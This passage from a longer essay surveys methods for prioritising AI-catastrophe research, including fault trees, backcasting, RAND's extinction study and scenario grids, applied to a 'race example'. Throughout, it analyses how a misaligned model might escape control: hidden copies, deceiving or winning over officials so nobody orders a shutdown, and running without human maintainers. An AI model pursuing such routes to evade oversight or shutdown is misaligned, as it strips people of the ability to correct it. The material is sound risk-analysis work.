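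In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded. Their estimates ranged from 16 to 95 per cent, and together gave a 0.4 per cent chance of AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. The 16 per cent was the probability that running costs would fall far enough once suitable algorithms existed. Critics thought this was far too low for a conditional estimate, because people who had such algorithms would use them to improve chips and software, which would bring the costs down. Forecasters can therefore call an estimate conditional without having thought through what the condition would change.

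The number of stages doesn't determine the result, however. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated about a 5 per cent chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. His argument had roughly three premises: people can build power-seeking AI, safe AI is much harder to build, and the unsafe AI then disempowers humanity. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave the same premises probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to about 77 per cent. He suspected that even this was too low, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy.

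A more recent argument shows how much an estimate depends on what its stages leave out. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reached a 2.6 per cent chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI by multiplying five stages, including a 70 per cent chance that ordinary training makes AI safe enough and a 60 per cent chance that people shut it down after a near miss. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that the blogger used general caution to set the odds at each stage. By that reasoning, he wrote, one could give humanity a 99 per cent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years and conclude that it has a 63 per cent chance of dying. He also listed routes that the five stages don't cover, such as misuse. Bentham's Bulldog had separately put misuse at 8 per cent, about three times the five-stage estimate.

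Much of this quarrel is about the size of the total, which matters less for choosing research questions. If the probability given to every step is somewhat too low, the total will be much too low and may fall on the wrong side of a threshold, but the order of the questions will stay the same as long as the uncertainty about each step keeps the same proportions. Giving middling probabilities does more damage to the ranking, because a 0.5 can mean that experts have measured something and found both outcomes equally likely, or that they have no idea. A writer who records only the 0.5 loses the information that put D at the top of the table.

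### Two procedures for ranking questions

Murray and colleagues, who have worked mostly on cyberattacks so far, ask for ranges instead of single numbers. Their method has six steps. First, they choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. In cybersecurity this gave 560 combinations, which they cut down to a manageable set. Second, they break each scenario into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage. Third, they estimate all of these for a world without AI help.

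The fourth step is to pick measurable signs of what an AI can do, usually its scores on standard tests. In the fifth, experts estimate how each number would change if an attacker had an AI that could solve test problems up to a certain difficulty. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two, then discuss and revise their answers. In the sixth, a computer simulation draws a value for each number from the experts' ranges, calculates the total harm, and repeats this many times to get a spread of results.

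The spread makes a ranking possible. Analysts can check which number's uncertainty most raises the upper end of the total, or which disagreement between experts matters most. Murray and colleagues expect that the most useful questions may at first concern quantities such as the number of attackers or the size of the damage, because quantities, unlike probabilities, aren't capped at one. A search for stalls can miss these questions, since a story about one attacker succeeding once gives a reader no reason to ask how many others are trying.

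Working through one scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work, and few people know both AI and the relevant field. To save effort, the team doesn't estimate AI's effect on any cyberattack stage that already succeeds more than 85 per cent of the time, since the success rate has little room to rise. To test its review process, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer in a field with plenty of past incidents for comparison. The method is also meant to cover loss of control, which has no record of past cases and no "world without AI" to use as a baseline.

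The Forecasting Research Institute's *conditional trees* start from people's beliefs rather than from an attack. Between May 2022 and October 2023, its researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record. Each interviewee first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. They then named events at least 10 per cent likely to happen that would significantly change that estimate. Interviewees could win $1,000 if one of the most valuable questions came from their interview.

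The researchers turned these events into 75 questions precise enough to be settled later. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much they would revise their estimate of extinction risk if it did or didn't happen. The team compared 13 of the questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions due for an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The popular questions were easy to beat, though, because people had written most of them out of interest in the topics, not to help predict extinction.

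The top question asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. Learning the answer would remove, on average, only about 6.3 per cent of the forecasters' uncertainty about extinction. The second question asked whether AI systems would take basic powers away from people, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1 per cent of a country's population for more than a year. Its answer would remove 3.6 per cent.

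These rankings depend on whose beliefs the researchers measure. The superforecasters cared most about visible harm, while the experts put more weight on whether developers had managed to align advanced AI. McCaslin and colleagues warn that the groups were small and that most experts were worried while most superforecasters were sceptical, so they can't tell whether profession or outlook explains the difference. The forecasters also spent no more than a minute on some questions. They were predicting their own future changes of mind, which the institute can't check until the first answers arrive in 2030. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opens ten of the project's questions to public forecasts.

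A conditional tree also has a slightly different purpose. It is used to find informative questions, but a researcher needs questions that are informative and can be answered before the harm happens. News of mass deaths would be highly informative, but no experiment could provide it early, and it would come too late to prevent the deaths. In the race example, a team could use a sealed network to test how well defenders find hidden copies, which would give a partial answer about D within months.

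### Whether anyone can check the ranking

Jackson and colleagues argue that building a risk model is useful even before anyone adds numbers, because it reveals assumptions, gaps in the evidence and bottlenecks, the steps on which a whole route depends. A bottleneck may or may not also be a gap in the evidence. C and D are both bottlenecks in the four-step story, and only D has almost no evidence behind it. The evidence about C is good, and C is a bottleneck because the model has to get out before its copies can hide. The claim that building a model is useful without numbers rests mainly on the experience of people who build such models, some of whom, including Malcolm Murray, wrote the paper.

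The usual way to test a risk model is to compare its predictions with what happened, as insurers do with floods. AI catastrophes haven't happened, and the point of the model is to help prevent them. The workshop found no agreed standard to use instead. Modelers can partly make up for this with *sensitivity analysis*, changing one input at a time to see how the result changes. If large changes to an input hardly affect the result, that input's accuracy doesn't matter much. Modelers can also check whether the ranking stays the same when different experts supply the estimates. A ranking that passes both checks is consistent, but it could still be wrong, for instance if every expert has overlooked the same route to catastrophe.

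Individual steps are easier to test than a whole model. Researchers can run a controlled trial of one step, for example by measuring how much an AI helps beginners break into a computer, and compare the result with the experts' estimate. Workshop participants also favoured using several models built on different assumptions. Two models' estimates of expected damage might differ tenfold while the same safeguard ranks first in both, and that agreement may be enough for setting priorities. Participants doubted that the available data could support very fine-grained models, which can look precise while depending heavily on guesses.

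### Whether researchers need the story at all

When someone asked Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, online why so few people had written concrete accounts of how AI leads to catastrophe, he replied that anything concrete is almost certainly wrong and that it isn't clear what people would do with it. He said a detailed story takes a long time to write, and a reader with the right background will soon find an obvious mistake in it, which is demoralising. But he acknowledged that such stories might be useful to people with many different views, including sceptics.

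The questioner was surprised. He or she had assumed that researchers choose their work according to the catastrophe they fear, so that someone worried about a world run by AI systems that nobody understands would study different things from someone worried about a single system with a slightly wrong goal. Christiano answered that most researchers have expectations about narrower matters, such as how explicitly AI systems will represent their preferences, how those preferences relate to training, and how well people will understand the systems. Researchers can investigate any of these without predicting what will happen in which year.

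He is probably right that good questions don't have to come from stories. An engineer who has never read about a company and its rival could still wonder whether defenders can find hidden copies of a model. But to say how much the answer matters, the engineer needs some account of what has to happen before the copies exist, what follows if they survive, and how else people might lose control. In the race example, four lines and some rough probabilities were enough, far less than the year-by-year narrative that Christiano considered so hard to get right.

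## Working backward from a fixed catastrophe

A writer who works forward may never reach the catastrophe, as happened with Kokotajlo's unfinished draft for 2027. An analyst who works backward asks what must have happened for the catastrophe to occur, then asks the same about each answer until the answers describe conditions that exist today.

### Backcasting

The Canadian researcher John Robinson introduced the term *backcasting* in a 1982 paper on energy policy. Energy forecasters mostly extended past trends in demand, which was little help to a government that wanted to change those trends. Robinson proposed choosing a desirable future decades away and working back to the decisions that would bring it about. In the method he set out in *Futures Under Glass* (1990), the analyst fixes the goals and constraints, describes the present system, builds scenarios that connect the two, and checks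 each scenario's effects on the economy, society and the environment. The Swedish researcher Karl Dreborg argued in *Essence of Backcasting* (1996) that the approach suits complex, long-term problems, especially when current trends are part of the problem. He valued it more for discovering options than for proving that any of them would work.

Robinson and Dreborg wanted to reach their endpoints, and a planner who wants a low-energy society needs only one route that works. AI risk researchers want to avoid their endpoints, so they have to worry about every route. They therefore benefit most from finding a *necessary condition*, which all the routes share. If nobody can explain how that condition would come about, the analyst has found the backward equivalent of a stall.

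### Fault trees

Engineers use a stricter version of the same idea. A *fault tree* starts with a *top event*, the failure the analyst wants to explain, and branches downward into its possible causes. The branches are connected by AND gates, where every event below has to happen, and OR gates, where any one of them is enough.

Suppose the top event is a data centre losing power in a storm. Both the grid and the backup have to fail, which makes an AND gate. The backup fails if the generator doesn't start or if it has no fuel, which makes an OR gate. Suppose also that the grid has a 10 per cent chance of failing, the generator 5 per cent and the fuel supply 2 per cent, all independently. The backup then fails with probability 1 − (0.95 × 0.98), or about 6.9 per cent, and the data centre loses power with probability 0.1 × 0.069, or about 0.7 per cent.

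A *cut set* is a group of events that together cause the top event. It is *minimal* if removing any one event would leave the rest insufficient. This tree has two minimal cut sets, {grid, generator} and {grid, fuel}. Grid failure is in both, which makes it a necessary condition as long as the tree includes every cause. Suppose the engineer forgot that a flood in the switch room would cut off both supplies at once. The flood is a minimal cut set by itself, so grid failure is not necessary. A 1 per cent chance of a flood raises the total to about 1.7 per cent and changes the engineer's best guess about what to protect.

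The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first to use fault trees and event trees on a large scale to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. Jackson and colleagues point out that this kind of analysis assumes engineers can broadly identify the possible failures in advance. That assumption is reasonable for a reactor with well-understood parts, but AI systems work in open-ended settings, reach decisions in ways that people can't inspect, and can fail in ways that hide the error. A fault tree for AI is therefore probably missing branches under its OR gates, and psychologists have found that people readily overlook such omissions.

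### Outcome-first threat scenarios at AI companies

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, starts with a set of catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, then describes *threat scenarios*, the causal pathways that could produce them. Meta planned to judge a model by whether it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of these scenarios. In fault-tree terms, the test is whether the model supplies an event that an attacker couldn't get from any other branch of the OR gate.

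This makes testing manageable, because the company knows which abilities to look for. It also means that the company can only find paths to the outcomes on its list. Meta's list had no entry for an AI escaping its makers' control, so working backward from it, however carefully, would not have led to the race example.

The problem goes beyond Meta. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, many of them from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, and their policies tended to concentrate on fixed categories such as cyberattacks and weapons. On loss of control, they typically described open research directions instead of the safeguards the reviewers wanted. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company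 may be doing more than its policy requires.

### The RAND extinction study

In May 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, an American think tank known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They took human extinction as their fixed endpoint and asked whether AI could cause it, leaving aside whether an AI would want to. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* and said he had started as a sceptic.

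The team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat". They reasoned that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for any available tool to kill them all. One convincing scenario would disprove the hypothesis. The team looked for one by examining three things that people commonly regard as threats to the species: nuclear war, engineered pandemics and deliberate heating of the climate.

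The nuclear route failed for physical reasons. The researchers considered a government giving AI a role in launch decisions, an AI deceiving the people who make those decisions, and an AI seizing control of the weapons. They concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors who could eventually rebuild.

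In the pandemic scenario, the obstacle was killing the last survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thought a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. The team judged that an AI could probably cause a pandemic with close to total lethality, but that isolated communities would cut themselves off. The AI would then have to find and kill them while the people who ran its power stations and data centres were dying. The researchers "were not able to determine" whether this was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study.

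The climate route came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming wouldn't be enough to cause extinction, because people could move toward the poles, but industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. The researchers called deliberate heating with these gases "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". However, an AI would have to organise manufacturing on a huge scale and hide the purpose from international monitors, and they wrote that it was "unclear how AI might be instrumental".

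The team had an answer on the nuclear route, and more research would probably not change it much. On the other two routes, it left open whether an AI could outlast the people who maintain it and how it could direct a vast industrial project unnoticed. Someone looking for research priorities should care most about these two questions, though a reader who wants a verdict on extinction may find them the least satisfying part of the study.

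The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis hard to refute. A scenario that might work doesn't count against it, so every unresolved doubt favours the sceptics. The team acknowledged that an adversary might combine several methods, so no single method would have to reach every survivor. But they mostly tested the routes separately, without asking which of them could happen together.

Across the three routes, the team found four things that an AI would need:

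- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

The team reasoned that an AI lacking any one of the four would fail. Vermeer nevertheless thought it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps without intending to. Researchers can use a list like this to know what to watch for. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, also sceptical, had similarly proposed checkpoints on any path to extinction that would show when a hypothetical danger was becoming pressing.

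The first item is less secure than the other three. The study found extinction implausible unless someone deliberately sought it, but that finding applies to the three routes it examined. All three are weapons in some form, so it isn't surprising that using them requires intent. An AI that sought land or energy and didn't care what happened to people might cause extinction without aiming to, much as people have wiped out animals whose habitat they wanted.

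Based on this work, Vermeer's priorities were to reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most potent heat-trapping gases and improve pandemic surveillance. He also supported AI safety research, partly because it would reduce smaller and more certain harms, but opposed halting AI development because people would lose its benefits. Most of these priorities have little to do with AI, which is a strength of working backward, because people can block a necessary condition without knowing how an AI would bring it about. Fewer warheads and better disease surveillance would help whether the attacker was an AI, a government or a cult.

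### Whether extinction was the right endpoint

A month later the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on threats to humanity's survival, published a reply, *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). Its two main objections were that the study gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods the researchers had thought of, and that an AI that wanted power would not need to kill everybody, since conquerors seldom do. In May 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, which the Observatory calculated as roughly 0.01 per cent of the population. The Observatory argued that taking control therefore requires much less than causing extinction, and that an AI in control could then cause extinction by any means, over any length of time.

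The Rotterdam figure makes conquest look too easy. The bombing came on the fifth day of an invasion, and the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in the country and could have gone on to destroy other cities. A model running in a company's data centre has no such army. The Observatory suggests that it might manipulate what people believe, or steal money and hire them. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain how hired or deceived people would become a force that a state couldn't defeat. The forward race example stopped being plausible at this same last step, and the historical comparison doesn't solve the problem.

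One reader replied that the Observatory was moving the goalposts, because RAND had deliberately limited its study to methods capable of causing extinction. Vermeer's account supports this. He wrote that a global catastrophe or the collapse of society "was not enough for us" because the team wanted to take extinction seriously. Someone responded to the reader that control matters even for extinction, since whoever rules a population can order part of it to kill the rest.

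The reader is right that RAND left out smaller catastrophes deliberately. But the study may also have missed a path to extinction in which an AI already rules. Such an AI could build up stocks openly, send people to look for isolated communities, and take centuries over it. The obstacles that blocked the pandemic and climate routes depend heavily on an AI having to act in secret, quickly, or without human help. Losing control is therefore both a separate endpoint and a possible step towards extinction.

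Other work at RAND shows how much the choice of endpoint affects which questions arise. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) started from situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI. They found no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead there, how safeguards would interact with those capabilities, or what the best warning signs would be. They also found that no one had set clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and they warned that containment might fail if an AI gained significant resources before anyone noticed. None of these questions appears among the obstacles in the extinction study, which focused more on how many people would survive than on how much warning they would have.

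By November, Vermeer himself was working from a different endpoint. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assumes an AI that has already spread around the world and threatens human well-being or the continuity of government. It examines three extreme responses: high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, a global shutdown of the internet, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system. The unknowns are now whether such measures would work and how much damage they would do. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) put role-players in the middle of a similar crisis, and they wanted above all to know who or what was attacking them.

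The first row of branches beneath the top event can matter nearly as much as the event itself, and the analyst chooses both. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also began with extinction, among other catastrophes, and arrived at a catalogue of research questions about governance. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers catastrophe likely by default. Beneath the outcome they placed four sources of risk: failure to control powerful AI, misuse by malicious actors, war between great powers, and permanent authoritarian rule. RAND's team had placed three physical means of killing there. An analyst who begins with weapons will end up asking about stockpiles and survivors, while one who begins with political failures will ask about laws and treaties.

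### The race example worked backward

In the race example, the top event is that a misaligned model holds decisive power that people can't take back. At least three things must then be true: the model can get what it wants, nobody switches it off, and it keeps working for as long as it holds power. Each of these can happen with or without people's cooperation, as the table shows.

| Condition | Without people's cooperation | With people's cooperation |
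|---|---|---|
| The model can get what it wants | It directly runs systems that people can't do without | Operators carry out its instructions |
| Nobody switches it off | Copies survive where nobody can reach them | Officials don't order a shutdown, or nobody obeys |
| It stays in working order | Machines supply power, chips and repairs | Technicians and suppliers keep doing the work |

An AND gate joins the three rows, and an OR gate joins the two cells in each row. Choosing one cell from each row gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 minimal cut sets. The forward version ended at one cell, the copies that survive outside the company. That cell appears in four of the eight sets, so the other four don't require the model to escape.

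The combination in the right-hand column becomes more worrying if one cause can produce all three cells. Write H for such a cause, for example a widespread belief that the model is the country's only protection against a rival. Call the left-hand cells R, C and M, from top to bottom. If H stands for the whole right-hand column, the tree reduces to

(R or H) and (C or H) and (M or H) = H or (R and C and M)

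The eight combinations become two. Either H happens, or the model has to manage all three conditions by itself. If the operators, officials and technicians each had an independent 10 per cent chance of cooperating, all three groups would cooperate one time in a thousand, but if a single belief persuaded them all together, they would do so one time in ten. Like the flood in the switch room, H is a shared cause that an analyst would miss by studying the groups separately.

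This suggests a question that the forward version didn't, which is whether the same deception, fear or dependence could win over everyone whose help the model needs. Their cooperation also has to be hard to withdraw, or they could take their power back by stopping. Dictators stay in office partly because each subordinate expects the others to keep obeying, and a similar expectation might protect an AI that most people want gone. Political scientists know a good deal about when such expectations collapse, but it is much less clear whether their findings apply to a ruler that can speak privately with every subordinate at once.

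The bottom row raises a second new question: who would replace broken chips a year after people lose the ability to withdraw the model's authority? The forward chain ended at that loss, so its writer had no reason to ask. RAND's team made survival without human maintainers a necessary condition for extinction. If the endpoint is loss of control instead, the model could either survive without maintainers or depend on them, because they are still alive and may keep working. An engineer could estimate how long a data centre would run if its staff walked out, and how many outside suppliers it would need after that. Those estimates would show how much of the left-hand column is realistic in the near future.

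The top event also includes the words "can't take it back", so the analyst has to list the ways people might try. The forward version included shutting down the model and deleting its copies. Working backward adds the measures in Vermeer's November paper, along with strikes, cutting the power supply and ignoring the model's instructions. For each option, the analyst has to explain why it would fail or why nobody would try it. Another research question is how long people would have before the last of these options stopped working.

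Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists what AI would need to get much better at: planning over long periods without help, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems, and resisting attempts to shut it down. These AI abilities are worth testing, but testing only them would teach us little about the right-hand column, where much depends on how people behave. For example, if no official were willing to order a shutdown, the AI wouldn't need to be able to resist one.

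The backward version also has a large gap, because it leaves out almost all of the race. Nothing in the table requires a rival two months behind, a nervous safety team or leaders who decide to carry on. A rival is one possible source of H, but people could lose control without one. So the analyst never reaches the question of how strong the evidence must be before leaders will pause, which came up at the third step of the forward version. Working backward also doesn't explain why successor models would share the first one's aims, because the tree takes the misalignment as given.

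### Tracing in both directions

Each direction reveals things that the other misses, so a careful analyst might use both. Wisakanto and colleagues have designed a framework that does this by adapting the reactor engineers' methods to AI. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors work through a list of *aspects* of an AI system rather than starting from ready-made scenarios. The aspects fall into four categories: the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its *affordances* (what its surroundings allow it to do, such as spending money or using the internet), and the areas of life it could affect. For each aspect, assessors ask how it could act as a bottleneck and how it interacts with the others. They also ask what could go wrong if the system is good at something or bad at it, so the assessment can include disasters caused by incompetence.

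The assessors then trace pathways forward from the system's characteristics to harm in society, and backward from the harm to the characteristics that would make it possible. They place each risk in a band instead of calculating an exact probability, and record their assumptions and doubts.

In the race example, an analyst tracing forward might start with the model's skill at writing persuasive reports and reach the officials who read them. An analyst tracing backward might start with officials who won't order a shutdown and ask what they would have to believe. The two traces could meet at a situation in which the officials deciding whether to switch the model off rely on it for their information about the rival. If the traces don't meet, the gap between them is a stall, and the analyst knows what comes before and after it.

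The framework's list should help with coverage, since it makes assessors consider aspects that no popular story mentions. But it covers only the features of AI systems, so assessors could fill in every category and still leave out the outside pressure that keeps the model running, such as a rival company's progress or a president's fear of losing to China.

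## Crossing two uncertainties to make four scenarios

The two-axis method is meant for forces that are uncertain and outside a company's control, such as a rival's progress or a president's fears. It crosses two of them to make four contrasting scenarios.

### How planners build the grid

Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde's *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability* explains a common version of the procedure with an invented company that mines rare-earth metals for electric car batteries. The company starts by asking what it will be worth in five years. Its planners list the driving forces, meaning anything that could affect the answer, such as electricity prices and the spread of charging points. They group forces that influence one another and work out what each group leads to, such as how many electric cars people buy.

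The planners keep the groups that matter most to the company's value and give each one two extreme but believable outcomes. For example, car sales might be 20 million or 100 million, and interest rates might be very low or as high as 15 per cent. The planners then rank the groups by uncertainty and cross the top two. They write a story for each of the four combinations, covering what happens, in what order, who does it and why.

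The company can now test a plan against each scenario. Borrowing money to open a second mine would pay off if car sales were high and interest rates low, but the same loan could ruin the company if sales were low and rates high. If a smaller mine would survive in all four scenarios, the managers might prefer it even though it earns less in the best one.

Writers explain how each world comes about in the last stage, after the four endings are fixed. A writer could get stuck there and find a stall, but one who has to reach a given ending can usually invent a way.

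### What Shell learned from its first grid

The method grew out of work at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, recalls an early attempt at Shell's French company, where he was a planner. The team crossed two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up an oil market that favoured its national companies. They soon realised that describing all four worlds in as much detail as a normal plan would almost quadruple their work.

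They also found that the grid didn't help anyone make decisions, because it led to obvious, conflicting strategies. A later set of four worldwide scenarios had the same problem. Shell's top managers were used to risking millions on oil wells that might be dry, but they couldn't act on the scenarios.

Wack still thought the exercise was worthwhile, because studying the uncertainties led his team to ask better questions. They went on to examine what each oil-producing country would want. In every scenario, Iran would eventually pump oil faster than the industry found it, so the team concluded that, whichever scenario came true, Iran would stop trying to sell more oil and try to charge more for it instead. They reached this conclusion by asking what one actor would do next, as the writer of a forward chain does.

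Wack was describing his own success, and his account is one of two case studies still cited as evidence that scenario planning works. In the 1980s, former Shell employees founded a consultancy, Global Business Network, which turned the two-axis grid into a simple product for managers with little time and shrinking strategy budgets. By 2007 the grid was so widespread that Bishop, Hines and Collins complained in *The current state of scenario development* (2007) that most practitioners didn't know about the more than two dozen other techniques. The grid that became standard looks a lot like the stage that Wack's team had found useful mainly as preparation.

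### The trouble with choosing two axes

Bishop and his co-authors call it "devilishly hard" to capture the uncertainties of the future in two dimensions. Planners usually bring in a third factor only as a substitute, when one of the four combinations is implausible. Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues (2024), in *N-factorial scenarios*, argue that planners therefore systematically leave out critical scenarios.

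Roth and colleagues use the example of a published grid about digital technology. One axis runs from hands-off government to a government that actively builds new systems, and the other from managing business processes to managing collaboration. They object that neither pair is a true opposite, since a government could do some of both or neither. If each of the four ideas is a separate yes-or-no question, there are 16 scenarios instead of four. The original grid left out twelve of these, though someone would still have to decide which are worth a story.

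Choosing the axes also takes judgement. Planners are supposed to pick the most uncertain factors, but Derbyshire and colleagues found little in the literature about what "most uncertain" means. They borrow the example of a woman betting on three tennis matches. She knows the players in the first match well and expects it to be close. She knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she knows that one player is a professional and the other an amateur, but not which is which. She might give each player a 50 per cent chance in all three matches, although her evidence is very different in each.

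They suggest ranking factors by how little evidence the planners have, an idea from the economist John Maynard Keynes. This would distinguish the two meanings of 0.5 that caused trouble in the four-step race example, where a probability could reflect either good measurements or ignorance. Someone choosing research questions also needs to ask how easily evidence could be found. More study would barely improve a forecast of the first tennis match, but a single phone call could settle the third.

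According to Ramirez and Wilkinson's *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method* (2014), even people trained in the same tradition use the grid differently. Two teams could therefore start from the same list of forces and end up with different scenarios and questions, which makes agreement harder.

### What happens when planners add more uncertainties

The obvious remedy is to use more than two uncertainties, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Katzke's 2024 review for Convergence Analysis starts with a grid of nine worlds, few enough for a person to think through one at a time. The grid crosses three timelines for AGI (about five years, about 20 years, and business as usual) with three levels of difficulty for making AI safe. The timelines come from the economist Anton Korinek, and the difficulty levels come from the AI company Anthropic.

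Hua and Belfield, who studied whether the European Union could enforce its competition law as AI develops, used four variables with three values each and a fifth with six, which makes 486 combinations. They mostly examined the variables one at a time, which saves work but can hide how they interact. For example, Katzke points out that someone might prefer AGI to arrive in 20 years rather than five, and prefer safety to be easy rather than hard, yet want AGI sooner if safety is easy.

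Kilian and colleagues listed 14 variables with a total of 47 possible values, which makes 15,116,544 combinations. They cut these to four with *morphological analysis*, which works because many values can't plausibly occur together. The 47 values form only about a thousand pairs, and ruling out one pair removes every combination that contains it. Kilian and colleagues asked experts for forecasts on each variable and used a computer to find four scenarios that captured the main clusters of answers.

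The four scenarios are therefore summaries of what experts expected. Katzke warns that they predict the future only as well as the experts do, and his review had already cited evidence that AI experts forecast poorly. A future that few experts expect will also not form a cluster, so the computer is likely to drop the scenarios that would surprise them, which is a problem for anyone looking for unknowns.

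### The British government's five worlds

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) used a simpler form of morphological analysis, with more discussion and less computing. In 2023 the office chose five critical uncertainties: how capable AI would become, who would control and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how much countries would cooperate. Combining two extremes for each gave 32 combinations. The team removed those that didn't make sense, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The office consulted more than 70 experts but worked quickly, to be ready for the AI Safety Summit that November.

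For the 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science treated job losses and the use of AI as separate uncertainties, which brought the total to six. Taking two extremes for each would give 64 combinations, but the office again published five scenarios. Neither edition includes any response from the British government, because officials are meant to add their own policies and see what changes, though the 2023 text says it is implausible to imagine the government doing nothing. When a harm goes unchecked in one of these scenarios, the missing defence is left for the reader to add, so it doesn't count as a stall.

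The 2023 scenarios included a system so general that nobody could test it in every use, which led the office to call for new ways of evaluating AI. The office also asked whether the benefits of letting anyone download and adapt a powerful model are worth the risks. The 2026 scenarios generally assume that people will use AI more as it gets better, but the office acknowledges that laws, culture or limited access might prevent this, and notes that researchers are already working on related economic questions. In a new scenario, Augmented Growth, allied countries agree on safety standards but struggle to confirm that others are keeping to them. The AI Futures Project met the same verification problem when it wrote its US-Chinese pause.

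Some questions came up only when officials applied the scenarios to their own work. The Department of Health and Social Care took three of the five scenarios and treated highly capable AI as certain. It then asked how the health service would use such systems, and whether Britain would build its own or buy them from abroad.

The choice of five also left gaps. Two worlds in the 2023 set had the highest capability score, one with a safety score of 4 out of 5 and the other with 1. In the 2026 set, only Take-Off has the highest capability score, and its security score is 1. An official can no longer use the set to compare very capable AI that mostly behaves well with very capable AI that doesn't.

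Take-Off is close to the race example. An American public-private partnership controls the leading AI, China is not far behind, and the system has hidden aims. People dismiss the warnings, including a leaked memo suggesting that the system tried to copy itself to an outside server. By 2030 the AI controls critical systems. Take-Off explains that people handed over this control because of competition, but not which officials agreed to it or why they couldn't reverse the decision. The forward race example got stuck at this point, while Take-Off skips to the world afterwards. It also leaves the catastrophe to a section on the outlook to 2040, which lists things the AI "could" do.

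*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) criticises the British set for exploring possible worlds instead of what a government must be able to do. In the paper's first assessment, every threat scenario in its library fitted at least two of the five worlds. If that holds up, a good research question about any of these threats is likely to matter in more than one world.

### Ten endings from the Centre for Future Generations

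The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, began with 25 factors that could affect important decisions about AI. It set aside those that were mainly causes or effects of others, which left nine. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether one developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors. This gives 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers.

The team then looked for pairs and triplets of answers to rule out. Ruling out a single pair removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. CFG ruled out an arms race in which AI can't speed up AI research, because it thought governments wouldn't treat AI as a security priority without that speed-up. It also left out worlds with powerful, freely downloadable models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers.

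Both decisions hide good research questions. Political scientists could examine whether governments have raced for technologies that turned out less powerful than they hoped. And if powerful models could be public without large-scale misuse, it would be very useful to know what would prevent it.

A third rule is sensible but excludes too much. CFG ruled out futures without an international agreement in which one developer is a year ahead of everyone else while the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. That combination is impossible if the front-runner is American. But if a Chinese company were a year ahead of everyone else, both conditions would hold under CFG's definitions, and the rule discards that future too.

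After grouping what was left, CFG drafted about ten year-by-year stories and sent them to 20 experts from outside the AI industry. The drafts assumed that a state-backed race between the United States and China would lead to acute conflict. Some reviewers thought a long standoff was just as believable, so CFG wrote both endings. Both are useful to policymakers, who need to prepare for either, but a researcher should also record the disagreement as a question about what would push the two countries from a standoff into war.

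The finished work, CFG's *The future of AI*, has five scenarios with two endings each. CFG arranges them for readers by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or many control it. After eight months of work with nine factors, the team still found these two axes the easiest way to explain the results.

### The race example on two axes

For the race example, one axis can be the size of the developer's lead, from two months to the full year that CFG requires of a clear front-runner. The other can be the strength of the evidence that the model is misaligned, from test results that fit both a safe model and a deceptive one to an alarming result that outside experts can reproduce.

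| | Two-month lead | Lead of a year or more |
|---|---|---|
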